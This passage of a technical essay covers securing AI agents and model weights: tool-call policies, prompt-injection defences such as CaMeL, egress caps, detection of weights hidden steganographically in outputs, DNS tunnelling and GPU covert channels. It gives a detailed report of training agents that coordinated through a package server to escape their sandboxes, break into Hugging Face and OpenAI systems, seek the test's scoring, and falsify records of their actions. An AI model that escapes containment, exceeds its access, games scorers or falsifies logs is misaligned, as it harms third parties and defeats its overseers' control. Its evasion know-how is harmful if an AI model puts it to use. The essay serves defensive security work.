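Policies written by a language model are harder to trust. According to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), AWS lets users describe a rule in ordinary language and converts it into Cedar, its policy language. Someone should read the converted rule, because the gateway will enforce a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one. *Agenra* (2026) adds that a monitor can't enforce a rule missing from the policy.

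A system called Progent goes further and lets a model widen the rules during a task. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tried to exploit this by disguising malicious steps as routine ones that the user had already authorised. With a small open model as the agent, Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the disguised attack did no better, at 2.6%. The disguise may also have made the instructions less persuasive to the agent, so this is weak evidence that Progent resists a determined attacker. With Progent, the agent completed 27% of its tasks under attack instead of 45%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

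### Permissions and capabilities

An operator can set permissions for the user, the agent, the task and the individual call. For example, a clerk may be allowed to pay suppliers but not change salaries, while the agent may use the payment tool but not the customer database. The task may be limited to one invoice, and a single call to a maximum amount. AWS says its gateway can combine several of these conditions, including the user's role and the amount in the call.

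A call should go ahead only if every level allows it. If the gateway checked only the agent's permissions, a clerk could use an agent with broader permissions to do things the clerk isn't allowed to do, which is the confused-deputy problem again.

Permissions for a task are the hardest to write because they depend on what the user meant. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested 50 attacks in which an argument, such as a recipient, came from a trusted source but the user hadn't authorised it. Checking only the argument's origin let all 50 through. The paper's system, IntentFlow, also compares each important argument with a record of what the request permits, and stopped all 50.

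A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies one resource and grants the right to use it in a particular way. Ordinary permissions instead check the requester's identity against a list of who is allowed access. A program without a capability for the payroll can't get a more powerful program to open it, because the request itself must include the capability.

SecureClaw uses capabilities for private documents. When the agent reads an invoice, the gateway keeps the original and gives the agent a reference such as INV_42, with a short summary of the supplier, the amount and the due date. The reference expires, is tied to one user and session, and can be used only to send that version of the invoice to permitted destinations. The agent can tell the email tool to send INV_42 to a manager but can't turn the reference back into the full text.

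Capabilities can also change during a task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor that grants tools when trusted input arrives and revokes some of them when the agent reads untrusted text. For example, an agent might lose its email tool when it opens the invoice. The rule is simple and strong, but a payment agent couldn't do its job if it also lost its payment tool at that point.

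Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. In the Hugging Face incident, any secret that had already expired when OpenAI's models read it would have been useless. But an agent making one call per second can make 300 calls before a five-minute token expires, so it is probably more important to limit what the token allows.

### Access rules in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (2025), which makes authorisation optional. Tool servers that agents contact over the web should follow its login procedure, while those that communicate through a local program's standard input and output should take credentials from their environment settings. Local credentials can therefore end up where Anthropic's early agents kept theirs, and if the tool server shares a sandbox with code that the model writes, that code may be able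 to read them.

When a server requires a token, the Model Context Protocol (2026) ties the token to that server. The agent's software must name the server it wants a token for, and each server must check that the token was issued for it. A server must not pass the agent's token on to another service.

Suppose an agent uses one server to read invoices and another to make payments. A malicious invoice server could take the token it received and present it to the payment server. Under these rules, the payment server should refuse, because the token names the invoice server. This works only if the login service can issue tokens for a named server, and not all login services can.

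Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that an MCP deployment may span several systems and organisations, so it matters which server a token is for. But a valid token shows only that the agent may call the server, and it remains valid even if the agent has been misled.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, March 2025) introduced CaMeL, which aims to keep untrusted text from misleading the agent. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

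Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in his own design. An attacker can't add a step to the plan but can still corrupt the data it uses. If the quarantined model looks up Bob's email address in some meeting notes, planted text can make it return the attacker's address instead.

CaMeL fixes this by tracking where every value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design in detail. For the invoice, it would work as follows:

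1. The privileged model reads only the clerk's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program opens the invoice, gets the account number and amount from it, and makes the payment.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs these instructions and calls the tools.
3. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the account number and amount.
4. The interpreter labels both values with their source and with who may read them. Anything calculated from them inherits the labels.
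5. Before each tool runs, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the company's records to a stranger, the instruction has no effect because the program has no step that sends an email. If the hidden text supplies a false account number, the number is labeled as coming from the invoice, and the policy can block the payment or require the clerk to confirm it.

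### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with attacks planted in the data that the agent reads. Narisetty and colleagues report that, in its original evaluation on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

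Later tests found a larger drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports running CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with another when its policies were off, but only 37.5% with either model when they were on. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop makes sense because many banking tasks involve acting on information from a file. In the tests by Ameur and colleagues, a check modelled on CaMeL stopped all 50 attacks but refused 16 of 50 harmless tasks.

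Planning without seeing the data lowers task completion even when no policy blocks anything. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of industrial tasks. Averaged over five models, its completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower than an ordinary agent's. For the two strongest models the gap was 13.4 points, so it may shrink as models improve.

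*The LLMbda Calculus* also identifies a bug in CaMeL's interpreter, which treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into text. In another case, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever controlled the file could choose which tool to run. This happened with the policies switched off, and it shows that a fixed plan gives little protection if it allows every tool to be called.

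### Later designs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, the main alternative to CaMeL. Its planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance, and it hides tool results behind variables. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) summarises FIDES's policy as two rules: an agent whose context contains untrusted text may not make consequential calls, and confidential data may not go to unauthorised destinations.

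CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's whole program before it runs. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL might run a long investigation and detect only at the last step that the program never requests approval. CaMeLoT detects the omission at the start and sends the planning model the sequence of steps that breaks the rule, so the model can correct the program.

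Agents that call other agents create a new weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction, which the coordinating agent included in the summary it sent to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the data to an outside address.

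To fix this, they gave agents separate channels for instructions and data, and made the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL on each agent, and none succeeded with the separate channels.

CaMeL is a poor fit for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner has to anticipate every window and button. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, wrote plans with many alternative branches and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still influence which branch ran. For example, the agent could click on an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, because the plan included a step for closing such notices.

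### An invoice with a hidden instruction

The invoice shows what each kind of check contributes. Suppose the operator adds three protections one after another:

- **Tool allowlist:** the agent may read files and make payments, but not send email.
- **Per-call limits:** payments may go only to approved suppliers and may not exceed $5,000.
- **Data labels:** the account number and amount may not come from an untrusted file.

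The table shows what happens if the agent follows the hidden instruction.

| Hidden instruction in the invoice | Allowlist only | With per-call limits | With data labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the payment history to a stranger | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Pay a stranger's account | Paid | Blocked | Blocked |
| Pay a different approved supplier | Paid | Paid | Blocked |
| Pay the right supplier $4,900 instead of $4,200 | Paid | Paid | Blocked |
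| None (an honest invoice) | Paid | Paid | Blocked |

The labels stop every attack, but they also stop the legitimate invoice, because its account number and amount come from the same untrusted file. The operator can partly fix this by using the supplier name the clerk gave to look up the account number in the company's own supplier list. The clerk would then have to confirm only the amount. This works as long as the list is correct. *Agenra* notes that a monitor can follow its rules perfectly and still use a wrong address from a compromised directory.

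Another solution is to mark some untrusted data as acceptable in advance. Randori, the agent in *The LLMbda Calculus*, lets its planning model do this before that model sees any outside text. Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. Both times, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking such payments would have stopped the attack but made three of the 16 tasks impossible.

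CaMeL failed on the same case, which is outside its stated threat model. A label records where an account number came from, but not whether the invoice is genuine. A convincing forgery can also fool a human clerk, so companies usually phone the supplier or require a second signature.

### When people stop reading approval requests

Most of these systems ask the user when a policy can't settle the matter, which works only if the user reads the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

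Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people might be more careful with their own files. But the decline over a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

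Asking users for approval less often should help. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes agents that ask only when a call fails a policy check, and a planner, Prudentia, designed to reduce the number of such calls. Asking about larger decisions may also help. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them but only 3% of individual requests. Some of the plan rejections surely concern quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people do read plans. CaMeL's program would suit this kind of review because it lists every action the agent could take.

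Anthropic uses a second model to review each call. This classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did. It missed the other 11%, and an attacker can keep trying different wordings, so it doesn't replace fixed rules such as the $5,000 limit. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In the invoice example, the company could let the agent make small payments to approved suppliers without asking, and require a clerk to confirm any new account by phone.

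## Limiting network paths out of weight servers and tool sandboxes

Checks on tool calls don't stop an agent's own programs from opening network connections, and an intruder on a server that holds weights can bypass the harness altogether. Operators therefore also need egress control, which limits where a system can send data or how fast. Speed limits matter most on a weight server, because the weights are so large that a low limit makes them slow to copy out. A tool sandbox mainly needs limits on destination, since even a short message to the wrong system can do harm.

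### How long it takes to steal a terabyte

One terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits. An intruder with a 10 Gbit/s connection could copy them in about 13 minutes, probably before anyone read an alert. If the operator capped outgoing traffic at 10 Mbit/s, the copy would take about nine days.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, but gave no figure. OpenAI says it is adding alarms to its research network for unusual volumes of traffic, but also gives no figure. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how long a theft from either company would take.

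The cap has to apply to the combined outbound traffic of all the servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. Each share of a 1 TB model is 100 MB, so if every server had its own cap of 10 Mbit/s, the intruder could copy the whole model in 80 seconds.

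A low cap also restricts the service itself. A token can carry about 17 bits, so a service that produces a million tokens per second sends 17 Mbit/s. If the operator raises the cap to let those answers through, an intruder who replaces the answers with weights could send the whole terabyte in 5.4 days.

The operator can set a much lower cap for logs, backups, remote administration and all other traffic except answers. At 1 Mbit/s, stealing the weights by those routes would take about three months. But a cap can't block answers that contain stolen data while letting ordinary answers through.

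### Checking answers against the model

Users would soon complain if they received raw weights instead of answers, so a careful intruder would hide the weights in normal-looking text, a technique called steganography. For example, wherever "big" and "large" fit equally well, the intruder could make the server write "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. Filters that look for long strings of digits or improbable text would miss this.

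Rinberg and colleagues detect it by recalculating the answer. A language model gives each possible next token *i* a score, *s*ᵢ. In the method that vLLM uses, the software then adds a random offset, *g*ᵢ, and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the *i* with the largest *s*ᵢ / *T* + *g*ᵢ

The temperature, *T*, controls how much the random offsets affect the choice of token. The software generates the offsets from a number called a seed, so a trusted server with the same weights, prompt and seed can work out which token should have appeared at each position. It can check a whole answer in one pass, as in prefill, which makes checking roughly three to five times as efficient as generating. The server needs to check only a random sample of answers, as long as the intruder can't predict which ones it will check.

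The recalculated token doesn't always match, even on an honest server, because the rounding differences mentioned earlier can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens. If the check accepts two tokens at those positions and only one everywhere else, an answer of 1,000 tokens can hide about 20 bits instead of 17,000.

In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, the check reduced the amount an intruder could hide to less than 0.5%, which would make a theft take more than 200 times as long. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

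The method assumes that the checking server is secure, that nobody can alter the log of answers, and that the intruder has no side channel. It also can't detect a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the trusted copy would produce the same tokens.

The operator still has to decide how many mismatches should trigger an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tests a simple rule based on Rinberg and colleagues' scores. The rule raises an alarm at the first token that is both unlikely given the seed and low in the model's own ranking. When the intruder didn't know the seed, the rule missed every attack and raised an alarm on every stream of honest traffic. This happened because the intruder used only high-ranking tokens, while rounding on honest servers occasionally produced a low-ranking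 one. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine scores over time, so the result shows a weakness in this rule rather than in recalculating answers.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' alternative builds up evidence from many answers. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by:

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a kind that rounding rarely causes, and 0 otherwise, *q* is the highest plausible rate of such answers in honest traffic, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If *q* is 0.1 and λ is 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the evidence total by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. The monitor keeps seven of these totals, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. However long the monitor runs, its overall chance of raising a false alarm is at most 1%,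 provided the prompts and software stay similar to those used for calibration.

This monitor detected the intruder who didn't know the seed in every simulated attack, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knows the seed is harder to catch because he can change only the tokens that rounding might have changed anyway. The monitor always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers on Qwen3-32B, but never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Honest mismatches are more common on Qwen3-30B-A3B and make the intruder's changes harder to detect, so watching for longer might not help.

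The table applies these results to the service that produces a million tokens per second.

| Route out | Speed | 1 TB of weights | 1 GB of user conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast connection without a cap | 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| Connection with a cap | 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 13 minutes |
| Stolen data in place of every answer | 17 Mbit/s | 5.4 days | 8 minutes |
| Hidden in answers, at 0.5% of capacity | 85 kbit/s | 3 years | 26 hours |
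| Hidden in answers, at 0.030 bits per token | 30 kbit/s | 8 years | 3 days |

A model may well be obsolete after three years, so these checks could make it pointless to steal weights through the model's answers. They give user data much less protection, and keys almost none.

### Allowlists, proxies and name lookups

For a tool sandbox, the operator starts by blocking all connections and then permits the few that the agent needs.

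An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations. A firewall can enforce an allowlist of IP addresses, but many websites share addresses or change them, so operators often list domain names and use a proxy to enforce the list. The sandbox can reach the outside network only through the proxy, which checks the requested site's name against the list and makes the connection itself if the site is permitted. If the traffic is encrypted, the proxy normally sees the name but not the contents.

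One risky entry can undermine the whole allowlist. If a listed site fetches other web pages on request, the sandbox can reach those pages too. If a site accepts posts, agents can use it to exchange messages. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents wrote to outside websites. A proxy can reduce this risk by refusing uploads, although a request to read a page can still carry data in the page's address.

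Data can leave a network through name lookups even when web traffic is blocked. To find a site's numeric address, a program sends a query to a server called a DNS resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it queries a server chosen by the owner of that name. This query leaves the network even if the firewall would block the connection that normally follows. Whoever controls the outside server can read data hidden in the query and put more data in the reply.

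According to Claw Times, the security company Check Point found this gap in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. The sandbox blocked web requests but allowed any name lookup, so an attacker could extract conversations and uploaded files. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026. A safer resolver resolves only names on the allowlist and never forwards other queries. If all traffic goes through a proxy, the sandbox may not need a resolver at all.

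### How a package mirror can open the internet

Coding agents often need to install software packages, which normally come from public websites. A package mirror is an internal server that supplies copies, so the sandbox doesn't have to contact those websites.

Staff can fill a package mirror in advance and then disconnect it from the internet. An agent that broke into such a mirror could damage the packages or leave messages there, but the mirror would give it no route to the internet. Many mirrors instead download a missing package when someone requests it. This is more convenient but requires an internet connection, which an agent can use if it can control the mirror's requests.

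The allowlist may show only one harmless-looking entry for the mirror. To find everything a sandbox can reach, the operator has to list every system it may contact, then every system those systems may contact, and so on. Access gained through another system is called transitive access.

### OpenAI's sandboxes before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's sandboxes had this weakness, as the company's technical report on the July 2026 incident explains. Each training or evaluation run had its own container, with network rules that OpenAI controlled separately. Some runs had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a central service called WebCache. Packages came from the internet-connected service mentioned earlier, JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. In most runs, agents were not supposed to communicate with one another.

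Many runs used the same Artifactory credential. It allowed agents to write files as well as download packages, so any agent could, without exploiting a flaw, leave a file where others would find it.

The incident began when agents were given training tasks they couldn't complete. On 8 May, an agent needed documents from Google Drive but had no internet access. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had shared enough information to reach the internet through Artifactory.

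OpenAI noticed signs of the problem several times before it understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network, traced to agents using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
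| 5 July | An Artifactory outage, and an unauthorised user with control of the service | Rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential and blocked the known flaw |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Unusual requests involving Artifactory's credentials | Investigated and began stopping the evaluations |

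The repairs in early July dealt with the flaw OpenAI had found, but the sandboxes could still reach Artifactory, and Artifactory could still reach the internet. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again. The agents also created a new message board using directory names.

On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's firewall blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory, so the exception for packages defeated the purpose of blocking direct connections.

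### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and inferred that Hugging Face might host related material. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally made public, and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents used malicious datasets to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run commands. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrative access in several clusters.

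Besides running code on the 41 servers, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and a 731 MB private file from another security test. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, databases and messaging system. They stored files in an account belonging to a customer of another company and used a program hosted on Modal, a cloud service, to relay their traffic.

The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July, they exploited a recently published kernel flaw to escape from an Artifactory container to its host. From there they gained administrator control of a Kubernetes cluster. They read 956 secrets, including credentials for one of OpenAI's security monitoring tools. OpenAI reports that the attack did not affect customer data or its products.

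This attack inside OpenAI, not the one on Hugging Face, triggered the alert that led to the investigation. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. The matching credentials linked the two investigations nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

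OpenAI already monitored many models' chains of thought (their written reasoning) with software, but not in these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

### How many agents took part

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident at OpenAI's offices over six days. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research and the other two at METR, both AI safety organisations. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

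Only a small minority of agents found the board, but most of those joined the attack. Participation was higher once the attack was under way, when more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. The board let hundreds of agents use a method that one or two had discovered. It also let them divide up the work, and one agent wrote about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

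The two reports disagree somewhat about the agents' motive. OpenAI emphasises attempts to look up answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had already worked out how to produce the required answer but feared the scorer would disqualify them for getting it the wrong way. OpenAI says its scorer never checked how they got it.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have helped, but an operator can't rely on finding every faulty task in a large training run.

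The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. It is still safer to record network traffic outside the sandbox, because an agent would then have to break into another system to alter the records.

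### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and required them to run in microVMs. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models while it strengthened its research systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that this first pause began in late July and lasted two weeks.

The new design assumes that an agent may take over its sandbox, a supporting service or even a whole cluster. The main network changes are:

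- **Two independent layers:** One set of controls limits the sandbox's connections, and another limits those of the surrounding cluster.
- **No transitive internet access:** High-risk agents may not reach the internet directly or through another system. They may use only a service that supplies stored copies of web pages, and only if their task needs it.
- **Isolated services:** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing every service that the sandboxes can still reach.
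- **Fixed boundaries:** A sandbox or a hijacked service should not be able to change its own network rules.

OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them, and using its own models to search for gaps.

The rule against transitive access is probably the most important change, because it deals with the route the agents used. A second layer also helps, but only if it fails in different ways from the first. If each layer independently misses one attack in a hundred, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if both layers trust the same package server, an agent that hijacks that server gets past both.

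As an exception, the design lets some less risky research runs fetch live web pages through the storage service, with OpenAI's approval in each case. The service needs an internet connection for those runs, so a flaw in it could matter as much as the flaws in Artifactory did.

### The September name-lookup incident

On 20 September 2026, about a month after OpenAI announced its improvements, another agent in training reached the internet. *Durum ciddi*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, describes OpenAI's report in detail. The agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post. When its search tool didn't help, it tried to contact Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo directly. These attempts failed because OpenAI sent most web traffic to an offline store of saved pages.

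But the DNS resolver could still obtain real records from outside. The agent used DNS lookups to ask a public chatbot for the capital of France and received the answer "Paris". It then asked 18 more questions, 14 about the blog's author and four about ways to search the web or get better access. It never identified the author, and it told the user so.

OpenAI's monitoring raised its most serious alarm 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The system should then have stopped the training run automatically, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours, until engineers stopped it by hand. A separate switch that cut off the sandbox's network might have helped, since it wouldn't have depended on the training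 software shutting down properly.

Other agents had already tried the same route. 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, says OpenAI's monitoring had rated some of those attempts as less serious than they were. The system that watched for unusual name lookups didn't cover this training environment.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn reports that the company planned to resume training only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further. The agent had done little harm, but OpenAI had fixed the same kind of gap in ChatGPT seven months earlier and had apparently not applied that lesson to every sandbox it ran.

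Small leaks can also be serious when sandboxes contain private data. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI found 53 cases of ChatGPT users' images ending up on image-hosting sites. The users had not opted out of training on their data.

### Test environments connected by mistake

The agents in OpenAI's July and September incidents had to find a way around a network restriction. In the four Anthropic incidents described earlier, the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, so the models could get out without exploiting a flaw in a proxy or package server.

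OpenAI has disclosed a similar mistake in a test run by the security company Irregular. The exercise included a fictional target whose name matched a real website. The test environment had internet access, so OpenAI's model could reach the real site. It broke in, apparently treating the site as part of the exercise, and found and used credentials for it. Irregular paused the evaluations. Its investigation was still under way, but it had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

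This kind of mistake is much easier to prevent than the use of an unknown flaw. Before each run, a program inside the sandbox can try to open a few outside connections and look up a few outside names, then cancel the run if any attempt succeeds. Test designers can also give fictional targets names ending in ".test", which is reserved for testing and can't be registered as a public website.

Such a program would probably have caught Irregular's mistake. It could also have caught OpenAI's September gap if it tested name lookups as well as web connections. It would not have caught the July problem, because direct connections were blocked as intended. To find the route used in July, someone would have had to check what Artifactory could reach.

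## Timing channels through shared hardware

Two sandboxes on the same machine can affect how fast each other runs, even if they have no connection and share no files. A program that notices the change in speed learns something about the other sandbox. Network controls can't block this signal because it never crosses the network.

### How a delay carries information

These delays come from contention, which occurs when two programs need the same limited resource. A processor's cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When one program fills a shared cache, it pushes out some of the other program's data. The other program then has to fetch that data from main memory, which takes several times as long. Similarly, when one program writes heavily to a disk, another has to wait to use it, and two programs that compete for a processor core both finish later.

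A delay that is either present or absent can represent one bit. The speed of the channel depends on how many times per second the receiver can check for a delay. It also depends on noise, because other activity on the machine can hide a real delay or produce a false one. If a fraction *p* of the bits arrive wrong, the sender has to add extra bits so that the receiver can correct them. Information theory gives an upper limit on what remains:

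usable rate = raw rate × (1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*))

If 1.5% of bits are wrong, at most about 89% of the raw rate is usable.

Covert channels, which have a willing sender, are usually faster than side channels, which rely on an unwilling victim. In recent experiments with both kinds on one Nvidia processor, the covert channels were far faster.

### The page counters in Nvidia's GH200

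Nazaraliyev and colleagues studied the GH200 feature that moves data the GPU uses often from CPU memory to GPU memory. When the count of GPU accesses to a region of CPU memory reaches 256, the default threshold, the hardware alerts the driver, which moves the page in use. The researchers found two ways this feature carries information between MIG partitions.

The first involves the GPU's 256 counters, each of which covers only 2 MB of memory at a time. When programs use more regions than the counters can cover, the hardware reassigns some counters, and the old regions lose their counts.

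The researchers tested whether MIG separates the counters by running two programs in different partitions. The first program used a page almost often enough to trigger a move, then paused while the second used its own pages. Once the second program had used about 360 to 380 pages, the first program's page usually failed to move on time. The result was the same with MIG switched off, so the partitions made no difference.

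The second way involves the driver, which handles page moves in a series of steps. If the driver is busy with one tenant's memory, it is late to move another tenant's page. On an idle machine, a program can typically read CPU memory 20 to 30 more times before the move happens, and contention raises that number.

The table shows the rates the researchers measured between two cooperating programs. The values in the last column come from the formula above and are approximate because the measured errors include missing and extra bits as well as wrong ones.

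| Channel | Raw rate (bits per second) | Error rate | Usable rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters, one group | 8,500 | 1.5% | 7,500 |
| Counters, two groups | 15,500 | About 5% | 11,000 |
| Driver delays | 8,100 | 4% | 6,100 |

The driver channel worked in only about half the runs, because the researchers couldn't control how busy the driver was. The counters were much more reliable. The researchers had modified the driver to study the counters, but an attacker would need only ordinary user privileges.

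### What an unwilling victim gives away

In the side-channel tests, a spy program in one partition recorded delays in moving its own memory pages while a victim in another partition ran one of 20 language models. A classifier trained on earlier recordings identified the model up to 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. A classifier trained on one GH200 was right 72% of the time on another provider's GH200, which had a different driver version. An attacker who knows which model is running can choose prompts that exploit its known weaknesses.

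The spy could also estimate how much text a model had processed. For Google's Gemma 3 1B, its estimate of the total tokens in the prompt and answer was off by 4.6 on average. Most of those tokens were in the answer, since the prompts were only about a sentence long and some answers ran to 128 tokens.

These results probably overstate the risk to a large AI service. The clearest signals came from a program starting up and shutting down, whereas a commercial service loads a model once and keeps it running. The length test also ran one prompt at a time, while a busy serving framework processes many users' requests together. The largest of the 20 models had only about three billion parameters. A team that starts a small model for each job and stops it afterwards is much closer to the experiment's conditions.

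The spy could identify, with up to 89% accuracy, which of 25 CPU benchmark programs its victim was running, even though the victim wasn't using the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute this to a lock that the driver must take before reading a process's memory map. But they describe the lock as delaying page moves within the same process, so it isn't clear how it would let the spy detect another tenant's activity.

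A victim leaks information much more slowly than a willing sender can transmit it. Identifying one of 20 models gives the spy log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, from a 48-second recording. In that time, a willing sender could send about 390,000 raw bits through the driver channel. The recordings may contain other information that nobody has tried to extract, but it would be hard to extract enough to match a willing sender.

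### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it doesn't consider them a security issue. It said that the side-channel leakage is coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants don't share an NVLink connection. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attacks don't require the victim and the attacker to share that connection. They say that tenants can delay one another through the driver and memory operations even in systems with several GH200s.

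Nvidia's description of the leakage as coarse is fair so far when the victim isn't cooperating with the attacker. The researchers think they could refine the attack to count a victim's memory accesses to within 5%, but they leave this to future work. Nvidia's reply is much weaker when the sender is cooperating, because 8,500 bits per second is plenty for two programs to communicate deliberately.

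Each tenant in these experiments was a container with its own MIG partition, and all the containers shared one driver. Separate virtual machines would normally be safer, but Nvidia's virtual GPU software doesn't support Arm processors such as the GH200's CPU. The researchers therefore consider containers the strongest isolation available for sharing that chip.

Separate drivers might not be enough, since a manager program on the host would still serve all of them and could become a new source of delays. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also cite an attack called MIGraine, which leaked information between MIG partitions even when each belonged to a separate virtual GPU. A cloud provider can avoid the problem by renting each GH200 to one customer at a time.

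### OpenAI's agents in separate microVMs

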